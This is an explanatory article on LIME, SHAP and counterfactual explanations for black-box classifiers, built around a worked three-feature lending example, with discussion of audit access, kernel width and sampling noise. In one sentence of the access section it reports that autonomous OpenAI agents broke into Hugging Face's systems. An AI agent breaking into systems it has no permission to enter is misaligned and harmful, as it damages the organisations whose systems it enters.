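# Explaining black-box classifiers by changing their inputs: LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations

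## What can be learned by changing a model's inputs

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an e-mail, or "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. Most modern classifiers learn their rule from past examples, and the learned rule can consist of millions of numbers. The people who run such a program, and the people it classifies, often want to know what a particular decision depended on. An investigator can infer which parts of the input mattered, without examining the program's internals, by repeatedly changing the input and recording what happens to the output.

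The parts of an input are called features. A feature can be a person's income or age. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, also uses words in a text and patches of an image as features. A typical classifier computes a score from the features, often an estimated probability, and compares it with a decision threshold to choose the class. Querying a classifier means submitting one input and recording the output. A perturbation is a deliberate change to one or more features before a query.

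A black-box classifier is one that an investigator can query but does not inspect internally. Sometimes the owner doesn't allow access, and sometimes the investigator chooses not to look. Ribeiro and colleagues treat every model as a black box so that one method works for all of them. The three dominant approaches to explaining such a classifier by changing its inputs are LIME, which fits a simple model to perturbed copies of an input; SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features; and counterfactual search, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision.

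### Who has only queries

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three levels of access to a system. Black-box access lets a user design inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access includes everything, even the numbers the model has learned (its weights). Outside researchers usually have only black-box access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making many companies less open about their data and model designs.

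A regulator may also start with only black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives an external regulator, called in after an incident, as its typical black-box investigator. The EU's AI Act gives regulators more access, in stages. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 74*, authorities can obtain the documentation and data sets behind a high-risk system where their task requires it. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if testing based on the data and documentation has been exhausted or proved insufficient. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to the trade federation Leaseurope, and the rules for them apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

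Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, name trade secrets and the privacy of personal data as reasons for companies to limit outsiders' access to their models. They also describe an investigation that took place after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three external investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved.

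Customers are often in a similar position. Liu and Yang (2026) point out in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* that a hospital that buys a prediction model may receive only an interface that returns predictions. The hospital still has to decide whether to rely on the model. Banks face the same decision about models they buy, and guidance from the OCC, the US regulator of national banks, discusses how to validate them.

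A person turned down by a lender has the least information about the model, because they see only one input, their own, and one answer. In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which reported in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer is entitled to learn which personal data went into the assessment and how the firm used them. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because it is not an intelligible explanation. If the firm claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the material to an authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side.

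### A lender with three features

A small invented lender makes the ideas concrete. It records three yes/no features of each applicant, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- A: the applicant has a job.
- B: the applicant has no missed payments.
- C: the applicant has payslips.

The lender computes the score

f = 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.2B + 0.2AB

and approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. The last term is an interaction: it adds 0.2 only when A and B are both 1. C does not appear in the formula, so payslips have no effect on the score.

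Half of the applicants have a job, and half have no missed payments. The two facts are independent, so each combination of A and B describes a quarter of the applicants. Everyone with a job has payslips and nobody else does, so C always equals A. The table lists all eight inputs that a person could type into the lender's form.

| A | B | C | Score | Decision | Share of real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
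| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | approve | one quarter |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | approve | one quarter |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | refuse | one quarter |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | refuse | one quarter |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | approve | none |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | approve | none |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | refuse | none |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | refuse | none |

The main example is the applicant in the top row, (1,1,1), who has a job, a clean record and payslips. The formula gives this applicant a score of 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. The average score over real applicants is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.45, which is just short of approval and is a score that none of them receives.

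Eight queries cover every possible input to this model, so anyone who made them could work out the formula. This soon becomes impractical as features are added, because each extra yes/no feature doubles the number of possible inputs, and 25 features allow more than 33 million. Casper and colleagues argue that real AI systems have too many possible inputs for queries alone to give a complete understanding. Evaluators have to choose which inputs to try, and their choices bias what they find.

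### Contribution, change of decision, and use

Even the complete table does not say what "mattered" for the applicant (1,1,1), because the word covers at least three different questions.

One question is how much each feature added to the score or took away from it. The answer is a feature attribution, which gives one number for each feature. Contributions have to be measured against a baseline, such as the average score. The applicant (1,1,1) scores 0.45 above the average, and an attribution has to divide that difference among A, B and C. How to divide it is open to dispute, because the extra 0.2 from the interaction appears only when A and B are present together and belongs to neither alone. American lenders also need a baseline when they give the reasons for a refusal, as lending rules require. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on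 those notices, accepts more than one. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. The two baselines can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

A refused applicant may care more about what would have had to be different for the lender to say yes. A counterfactual explanation answers this by describing a changed input that would have received the other decision. The Court of Justice suggested something close to this when it proposed telling people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. An input can contribute to the score without changing the decision, as the table shows. A clean payment record raises every applicant's score, by 0.2 without a job and by 0.4 with one, but it never moves anyone across the threshold by itself, because the lender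 approves everyone with a job and refuses everyone without one.

Changing inputs can also show whether a model uses a feature, meaning that changing that feature alone changes the score for at least one input. A single pair of queries can prove that a model uses a feature, but proving that it does not requires checking every possible pair of inputs that differ only in that feature. In the lender's table, all four pairs that differ only in C have equal scores, so the lender does not use C.

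In the records of past decisions, every approved applicant had payslips and every refused applicant had none, so a person with only the records might conclude the opposite, that payslips decide everything. That error would matter legally under the American rule, because the reasons a lender gives must relate only to factors the system actually scored. Developers also need to know which inputs a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues recall a medical data set in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model that used the ID would look accurate in testing and then fail on new patients.

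All three questions are about the model. Even a perfect description of the lender's formula would not show whether having a job makes borrowers more likely to repay. Liu and Yang tested how often relationships found in models also hold in real patients. They had a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, list unexpected relationships in eight models that predict how stroke patients fare. Only 11% of the 601 relationships held up in patients who entered the trial later, compared with 6% for pairs of features drawn at random.

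### Perturbations, gradients and activations

An investigator with white-box access can examine a model's gradients or activations instead of changing its inputs. A gradient lists how fast the score would rise or fall if each feature moved by a tiny amount, and software normally computes it from the model's weights. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish methods that add up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one from methods that run the model on altered inputs and compare the results. The second kind, perturbation, needs only the model's outputs and does not require a smooth formula. It therefore suits models built from decision trees, whose scores move in jumps, so that the gradient is zero almost everywhere. It also suits the lender's model, because an applicant either has a job or doesn't, and a slope at A = 0.5 would not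 describe a real applicant. Activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network produces between input and output, can show that the network has computed something about a feature, but it takes a change in the output to show that the decision depends on it.

For some purposes, an investigator loses little by studying a model only through its inputs and outputs. Besides asking for unexpected relationships, Liu and Yang tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find faults through queries alone. They planted one flaw in each of 24 stroke models, such as a reversed risk factor or a subgroup whose risk came out too low, and included eight models with no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. It also wrote a simple formula to imitate each model. When the researchers repeated the exercise for two neural networks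 with the weights available, the formula accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the model's output, compared with 94.7% from queries alone.

However, the flaws were large, and the instructions listed the kinds of problem to look for. A script the researchers wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of them failed because the effect was real but small, but 15% of the 1,089 could not be found in the model at all.

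Goyal and colleagues compared levels of access more directly by training small neural networks to audit other models. In one of their three tasks, estimating a fairness gap (the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups), more queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. Access to internals was decisive in another task, detecting a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input.

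This last result qualifies a common argument for black-box audits, made in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), that their results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. The argument is right as long as the answers come from the system that people actually face, which is hard for an auditor to check from the answers alone.

### Inputs that never occur

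The lower half of the lender's table has a different problem. An applicant with A = 1 and C = 0 has a job but no payslips. Anyone can enter that combination into the form and get a score from the formula, but no real applicant has it. Such a query is an off-manifold input, which means that its combination of feature values never or almost never occurs in real data, even though each value can be ordinary by itself. If every possible input is a point in space, real data usually fill only a thin part of that space, which researchers call the data manifold.

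Real models also accept such inputs. The stroke models that Liu and Yang audited had one feature for whether the patient had received a brain scan and another for whether that scan showed damage. If an auditor switches the first from 1 to 0 and leaves the second at 1, the input describes damage on a scan that never took place.

It would be simple to ban these inputs if investigators could do without them. But take a second lender, with the formula

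g = 0.1 + 0.4C + 0.2B + 0.2BC,

which scores payslips where the first lender scores employment. Because C equals A for every real applicant, the two lenders give every real applicant the same score. No quantity of genuine applications could tell them apart. One off-manifold query can: the applicant (1,1,0) scores 0.9 with the first lender and 0.3 with the second, an approval against a refusal.

So only inputs that never occur can show whether a model uses payslips or employment. A learned model's behaviour is also least trustworthy at those inputs, because its training data contained no examples like them. Sarpong and Commey count off-manifold perturbations among the common ways feature attributions go wrong. An investigator needs such inputs to separate A from C, but the results may describe how the model treats people who do not exist.

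## LIME: fitting a simple model to perturbed copies of an input

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Local" means it explains one prediction at a time, and "model-agnostic" means it treats every model as a black box. Ribeiro and colleagues started from the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. LIME makes many altered copies of that input, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a short formula to the outputs. The formula is called a surrogate model, and its weights are the feature attribution.

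### From input to explanation

A classifier often represents its input in a form that people can't read, such as long lists of numbers standing for words. LIME therefore describes the input in parts that a person can recognise, which are words for a text and superpixels (patches of adjoining, similar pixels) for an image. An image with 50 superpixels becomes a row of 50 ones, written x′, and an altered copy is a row z′ in which some of the ones are changed to zeros.

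To make a copy, the 2016 algorithm randomly picks how many parts to keep, then which ones. It deletes the other words, or greys out the other patches, which turns the row z′ back into a text or image z. It then runs the classifier on z and records f(z), the estimated probability of the class being explained.

Copies close to the original count for more. Each copy gets the weight

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x,z)² / σ²),

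where x is the original input and D is a distance (cosine distance for texts, straight-line distance for images). The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. The original itself has weight 1, a copy at distance σ has weight 0.37, and a copy at distance 2σ has weight 0.02.

The surrogate, g(z′) = w · z′, adds up one weight for each part that is present. LIME looks for the surrogate that minimises

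L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

L sums over all the copies and is large when the surrogate is wrong about copies near the original. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if at most K of the weights in w are nonzero, and to infinity otherwise, so an explanation never lists more than K parts. The search covers a family G of candidate surrogates, here all linear formulas, though the definition also allows small decision trees.

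Trying every set of K parts would take too long, so LIME uses the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. LIME gradually relaxes the penalty until K parts have nonzero weights. It then fits an ordinary least-squares regression on those K parts to get the final weights.

Numbers need different treatment, because an age cannot be present or absent. Garreau and von Luxburg describe the standard software's method in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). The software divides each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make each copy (5,000 by default), it picks a random bin for every feature and draws a number from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. A feature counts as kept if the new number is in the same bin as the original. The explanation therefore refers to ranges,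 such as "age between 30 and 41", and two people who share all their bins get the same explanation apart from random noise. Many of the copies are unrealistic, because the software draws each feature separately, without accounting for correlations between them.

For categorical features, the explainer draws each value in proportion to how often it occurs in the training data, according to *Source code for lime_tabular* from DIANNA, a software package that includes LIME.

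### The lender's applicant

The lender from the previous section uses only three binary features, so LIME can use all eight possible copies of an input. The applicant here is (1,1,1), who scores 0.9. Removing a feature means setting it to 0, and D² is the number of features removed. Each feature is present in half of the lender's applicants, so drawing each feature's value independently at its real frequency would also make all eight inputs equally likely.

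| Features kept | D² | Weight at σ = 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A, B | 1 | 0.368 | 0.9 |
| A, C | 1 | 0.368 | 0.5 |
| B, C | 1 | 0.368 | 0.3 |
| A | 2 | 0.135 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.135 | 0.3 |
| C | 2 | 0.135 | 0.1 |
| none | 3 | 0.050 | 0.1 |

With only three features, the Lasso is unnecessary, so the surrogate needs only a least-squares fit, with a constant added. Removing any feature multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor, whatever else is missing. The features are therefore independent of one another in the weighted table, and the least-squares weight of A is the weighted average score with A minus the weighted average score without it. At σ = 1, that is 0.792 − 0.246 = 0.546.

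A general formula follows from asking what share of the total weight belongs to copies that keep a given feature. The share is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)).

Keeping A adds 0.4 to the score, plus another 0.2 when B is also present, which happens in a share q of cases. So the weight of A is 0.4 + 0.2q. By the same reasoning, the weight of B is 0.2 + 0.2q, and the weight of C is 0.

| Kernel width | q | A | B | C | Surrogate's score for the applicant |
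|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very wide | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.85 |
| σ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.546 | 0.346 | 0 | 0.886 |
| narrow limit | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |

The three rows describe the same lender and applicant and differ only in σ, which the user picks. The weights from a narrow kernel and a very wide one are both true of the lender, but they measure different things. In the limit of a narrow kernel, each weight is the drop in the applicant's score when only that feature is removed, which is 0.6 for the job and 0.4 for the clean record. With a very wide kernel, each weight averages that drop over cases where the other feature is present and cases where it is missing, so the interaction counts for half as much.

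With the very wide kernel, the weights add up to 0.8, the difference between the scores with everything kept and with everything removed. In the narrow limit they add up to 1.0, because each weight includes the full interaction between the features. SHAP's regression version, KernelSHAP, differs from LIME mainly in how it weights the copies, and its weighting makes the contributions add up to the difference between those two scores.

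LIME is right that payslips have no effect, but it can tell only because half of the eight copies are off-manifold inputs.

### What the original experiments found

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models whose reasoning they could read directly. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, restricting each model to at most ten words per review. LIME, with 15,000 copies and K = 10, recovered more than 90% of the words the models had used. A simpler method, which removes one word at a time until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect. The 90% figure measures recall, so it does not penalise LIME for listing words the model ignored. The models were also far simpler than the ones that need explaining.

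A more practical test used a classifier that sorts posts from internet newsgroups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It got 94.0% of held-out posts right, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues then collected 819 web pages on each subject, and the classifier got only 57.3% of these right, little better than chance. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%, so choosing by accuracy on the held-out posts would have favored the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

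To test whether explanations help people choose the better classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, explanations from both classifiers side by side. Most picked the one that did better on the web pages. They did so most reliably when the examples were chosen by submodular pick, which looks for a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover the important features without repeating each other. The word-removal method also led most people to the right classifier, though less often than LIME, so part of the benefit came from seeing any reasonable list of influential words.

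In a follow-up, workers with no training in machine learning marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and the classifier was retrained without them. Three rounds of this took each sequence of workers about 11 minutes in total and made the classifier considerably more accurate on the web pages.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students gave their opinion of the classifier before and after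 seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but there was no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and 12 students had already suspected the snow. Snow is also an easy cue for LIME because it occupies its own patches of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME cannot use superpixels to explain why a model calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, since the tint covers the whole image. Later experiments would need to test whether users notice less obvious faults.

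### Choosing the kernel width

In the lender's case, changing the kernel width σ moved the weights by 0.1 and did not change their order, but it can distort an explanation more than that. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg applied a slightly simplified LIME to the formula 10x₁ − 10x₂, in a data set with eight other features that the formula ignores. The features x₁ and x₂ matter equally, in opposite directions. With a kernel width of 1, their weights were about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the weight of x₂ disappeared, while the weight of x₁ was still clearly non-zero.

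Garreau and von Luxburg also analysed the standard software and found that, for a linear model, the kernel width no longer affects the weights, and each weight is proportional to the model's own coefficient. For nonlinear models, however, they found that a weight can change sign as the width varies, and they showed this with a model trained on wine data. A small change to the lender's scoring formula produces the same effect. If A and B entered the score as 0.3A − 0.4AB, the weight of A would be 0.3 − 0.4q, which is 0.1 with a very wide kernel, zero at σ ≈ 0.95, and −0.1 in the narrow limit. Two users who chose different widths could therefore disagree about whether having a job helps or hurts this applicant.

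The number of bins also affects the weight LIME gives a feature. Suppose LIME is explaining a linear model, a feature ranges evenly from −10 to 10, and the person's value is just above 0. With four bins, the feature's weight is about 3.3 times its coefficient in the model. With five bins, the person falls in the middle one, the bins on either side cancel out, and the weight is close to zero however large the coefficient is.

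Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels, because all the weights in the standard software approach zero as the kernel width does. But a wide kernel makes the explanation less local. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, object that LIME credits features that have no effect near the input, even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Their example is a model that uses one formula when a certain feature is negative and another when it is positive. Some of LIME's copies change that feature's sign, so the explanation also reflects the formula that doesn't apply to the input.

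The lender example also shows this if the lender adds 0.4 for a clean record when the applicant has a job, and 0.4 for payslips when the applicant doesn't. For the applicant (1,1,1), removing only the payslips changes nothing. But LIME gives payslips a weight of 0.4(1 − q), which is 0.2 with a very wide kernel and 0.11 at σ = 1. The weight goes to zero only as the kernel's width does. Whether this is an error depends on how large a neighbourhood "local" is meant to cover, which the user has to choose.

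There is no agreed way to choose the kernel width. *Green LIME* (2025), a paper on choosing LIME's perturbed copies more efficiently, notes that a reasonable width is hard or even impossible to specify when the shape of the model's decision surface is unclear, as it usually is with a black box. It adds that very irregular surfaces call for a small width. Sarpong and Commey recommend at least reporting such choices together with the attribution. For LIME, the simplest precaution is to run it at several widths and distrust any weight that changes sign.

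### Sampling noise

The lender needed no random sampling, but an image with 20 superpixels has more than a million possible copies. LIME queries a random sample of a few thousand, so another run can draw different copies and give a different explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant copies little weight, but Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, concluded that this weighting is a main cause of the noise. They took σ = 0.25, the default for images, and let D² be the number of superpixels removed. A copy that lacks one superpixel then has a weight of about one ten-millionth, and a copy that lacks ten of the 20 has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. If each superpixel has an even chance of staying, only about two copies in 100,000 keep at least 19. A run of 2,000 copies will usually contain none of these apart from the original, so almost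 all of its queries are wasted.

The software's default fit makes this worse because it uses ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights and so pulls them towards zero. When the copies count for almost nothing, the penalty determines the result. For the lender at σ = 0.25, A and B should get weights of almost exactly 0.6 and 0.4. If LIME queried each of the eight inputs once and applied a ridge penalty of 1 to the feature weights, both weights would be below one ten-millionth.

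Tan and colleagues measured the effect by running LIME with ten different random seeds on 100 photographs from ImageNet. They compared the 20 most important patches from each pair of runs using the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Even with more than 2,000 copies, the index was only about 0.4, or roughly 11 shared patches out of 20.

Tan and colleagues draw useful copies from the start. They keep each patch with probability q, the same q as in the lender example, and count all copies equally, whereas LIME keeps each patch with probability one half and weights the copies afterwards. They prove that both procedures approach the same answer as the number of copies grows. Their procedure gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies.

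The problem is smaller for tabular data. By default, the kernel width in the tabular software grows with the square root of the number of features, so distant copies keep a noticeable weight. Garreau and von Luxburg found that the ridge penalty makes practically no difference at the default settings. They also proved that LIME's weights converge to fixed values as the number of copies increases, and that a feature the model never uses anywhere gets a weight of zero, apart from noise. More queries can therefore remove the noise, but they can't determine which kernel width to use, because the fixed values are different for each width.

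### Sampling at the decision boundary

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) fits its simple model to points close to the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to another. If the input lies far from this boundary, nearly all of LIME's nearby copies may fall in the same class and reveal little about what would change the decision. ABLE first adds a little random noise to the input to create 150 neighbours. For each neighbour, it looks for a small change that flips the classifier's decision, then for a small change to the resulting point that flips it back. This gives a pair of points that lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. ABLE then fits a logistic regression to all the pairs to approximate the boundary, and the regression's weights are the explanation.

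The tests covered six data sets and three kinds of neural network, with 100 inputs per data set and ten random seeds. Khadka and colleagues measured how well each surrogate matched the network's probabilities using R², which is 1 for a perfect match. To measure stability, they added slight noise to the input and compared the five most important features before and after. Three of ABLE's four versions need the network's gradients, while the fourth, ABLE_HSJ, uses only queries.

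| Method | Average R² | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| ABLE, three versions with gradients | 0.880 to 0.906 | 0.915 to 0.932 |
| ABLE_HSJ, queries only | 0.831 | 0.901 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |

ABLE_HSJ is the only version of ABLE that works on a black box, and it is no more stable than GLIME. It also took two to four seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME. Its advantage in R² is large, but Khadka and colleagues tested each method on its own kind of neighbourhood. ABLE's was a small region around the input, where a simple formula fits more easily than it does across LIME's more scattered copies. On census data with one of the networks, LIME's R² was higher, at 0.946 compared with 0.874 for the best version of ABLE.

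ABLE also explains something slightly different from LIME, because its weights describe the direction in which the decision changes rather than how the score changes around the input. It relies on small steps, and Khadka and colleagues turned categories into numbers before running it, so a step can land between two categories, where no real input lies.

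## SHAP: dividing a prediction among the features

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, starts from an average score and divides the difference between that average and the actual score among the features. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 in cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should share what its members earn together. Sarpong and Commey note that Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko used this rule to explain single predictions before *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and connected it to LIME.

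### The Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee tell a story about three men who earn money according to the best quiz score among them. The first man gets five questions right, the second gets four and the third gets none, so together they earn $5, which they have to share.

In game theory, the men are players, any subset of them is a coalition, and a function v gives the payoff each coalition would earn by itself. Here v is the highest score in the coalition. A player's marginal contribution is how much the payoff rises when that player joins, which depends on who has already joined. The first man adds $5 if he joins before the second man, but only $1 if he joins after him.

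Shapley's solution is to let the players join one at a time, in every possible order, and to average each player's marginal contributions. The first man comes before the second in half of the orders, so he gets (5 + 1) / 2 = $3. The second man gets (4 + 0) / 2 = $2, and the third gets nothing. For M players, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the share of all M! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions with one other player, and 1/3 when both others have already joined.

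Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the $5. They asked another 30 to explain a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough but only 2 for a patient with both. The answers matched the Shapley values much more closely than they matched the values from LIME or DeepLIFT, an earlier method for neural networks. This suggests people find the rule fair in small cases where they know exactly how the payoff works.

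### From players to features

To explain a classifier, Lundberg and Lee treat the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. A coalition is a set of features that keep their actual values. The other features are replaced, because the classifier needs a value for every feature. The value function is the rule for choosing the replacement values, and so gives the model's output for every coalition.

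The usual choice in practice is marginal replacement. It takes the removed features from a sample of other inputs, the background data, without regard to the features kept. The value of a coalition is the average score over all the rows of the background data:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, z_rest) over the background rows z,

where x_S stands for the kept features of the input x, and z_rest for the remaining features of the row z.

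In the lender example, the background consists of the four kinds of real applicant in equal numbers. The applicant is again (1,1,1), with a job (A), a clean payment record (B) and payslips (C), and a score of 0.9.

| Features kept | Scores to average | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.45 |
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A and B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 |

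Keeping C as well changes none of these values, because C is not in the lender's formula. If A joins before B, it adds 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25. If it joins after B, it adds 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so A gets the average, 0.275. In the same way, B adds 0.15 or 0.2 and gets 0.175, and C gets 0. The three contributions add up to 0.45, which is the applicant's score of 0.9 minus the average score of 0.45.

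The calculation also divides the credit for the interaction between A and B, in one of several possible ways. Without the interaction term, each feature's contribution would be its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for B. The interaction adds 0.2 to this applicant's score but only 0.05 to the average score, so it accounts for the remaining 0.15. The Shapley value splits this equally, giving each feature 0.075.

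Some of the inputs used to calculate these values are off-manifold. For example, to find the value of keeping only A, the calculation gives the applicant's job to background applicants who have no payslips, a combination unlikely to occur in real data. Conditional replacement avoids this by drawing only values that occur together with the kept features, but it gives different contributions, and researchers disagree about which method to use.

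### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee consider every explanation of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ,

where the row z′ marks which features are kept, as in LIME, and φ₀ is the value with no features kept. They write x′ for the row that stands for the input itself, and fₓ(z′) for the value function. They then ask for three properties.

- Local accuracy: f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢx′ᵢ. The contributions and the starting value add up exactly to the model's output.
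- Missingness: if x′ᵢ = 0, then φᵢ = 0. A feature that is absent from the input gets no contribution.
- Consistency: if a second model f′ satisfies f′ₓ(z′) − f′ₓ(z′ without i) ≥ fₓ(z′) − fₓ(z′ without i) for every z′, then φᵢ(f′, x) ≥ φᵢ(f, x). If a feature adds at least as much in the second model as in the first, whatever else is present, its contribution must not be smaller.

Missingness has no effect on the lender's applicant, who has all three features. Payslips get zero because each of their marginal contributions is zero.

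The theorem in the 2017 paper states that the Shapley values are the only contributions with all three properties. It builds on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young, which also requires symmetry, meaning that two features that add the same amount to every coalition must get equal contributions. Lundberg and Lee listed symmetry as an assumption in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), but their 2017 paper calls it redundant. The lender example shows that symmetry is needed. Suppose an explainer always adds the features in the order A, B, C and credits each with what it adds. The contributions are then 0.25, 0.2 and 0, and the rule satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Only symmetry rules it out, because the rule always gives the benefit of an interaction to the feature that comes later in the order.

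Shapley's proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, shows why only one division is possible once symmetry is required. It uses slightly different conditions: the shares add up to the total, symmetric players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's share in a weighted sum of two games is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in each. Any game is a weighted sum of simple games that have value 1 when every member of a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. In a simple game, players outside the group add nothing and get zero, while the members are interchangeable and must share equally. The weighted sum of a player's shares in the simple games then fixes that player's share in the original game.

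The theorem takes the payoffs as given, so it applies only once someone has chosen a value function. If the lender's analyst replaced removed features with zeros instead of values drawn from real applicants, A would get 0.5 and B would get 0.3. These are also Shapley values and have the same properties as 0.275 and 0.175. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either pair.

### Comparison with LIME's weights

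| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, background of all applicants | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.45 |
| SHAP, removed features set to 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| LIME, very wide kernel | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 0.546 | 0.346 | 0 | 0.892 |
| LIME, narrow limit | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |

SHAP's first row differs from LIME mostly because the two remove features differently. In the LIME example, removing the job always leaves an unemployed applicant. With marginal replacement, half of the replacement applicants also have jobs, so removing the job changes the input only half the time.

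When both methods set removed features to 0, SHAP gives the same results as LIME with a very wide kernel, because the only interaction in the lender's model involves two features. The results would differ for a model that scores 1 for applicants with all three features and 0 for everyone else. For an applicant who scores 1, LIME with a very wide kernel gives each feature a weight of 1/4, and its surrogate predicts 0.5. The Shapley values are 1/3 each, which add up to the applicant's score of 1.

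The choice of weighting can matter more in larger models. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee compared the two weightings on a decision tree with ten features and found that LIME's weighting reversed the direction of some effects.

### Kernel SHAP

An exact calculation requires the values of all 2^M coalitions, which is more than a billion for 30 features. Each coalition requires one query for every row of background data, so 100 background rows multiply the number of queries by 100.

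Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, reduces the cost by turning the problem into a weighted regression like LIME's. It fits the formula g(z′) to the values of the coalitions, and gives a coalition that keeps |z′| of the M features the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ],

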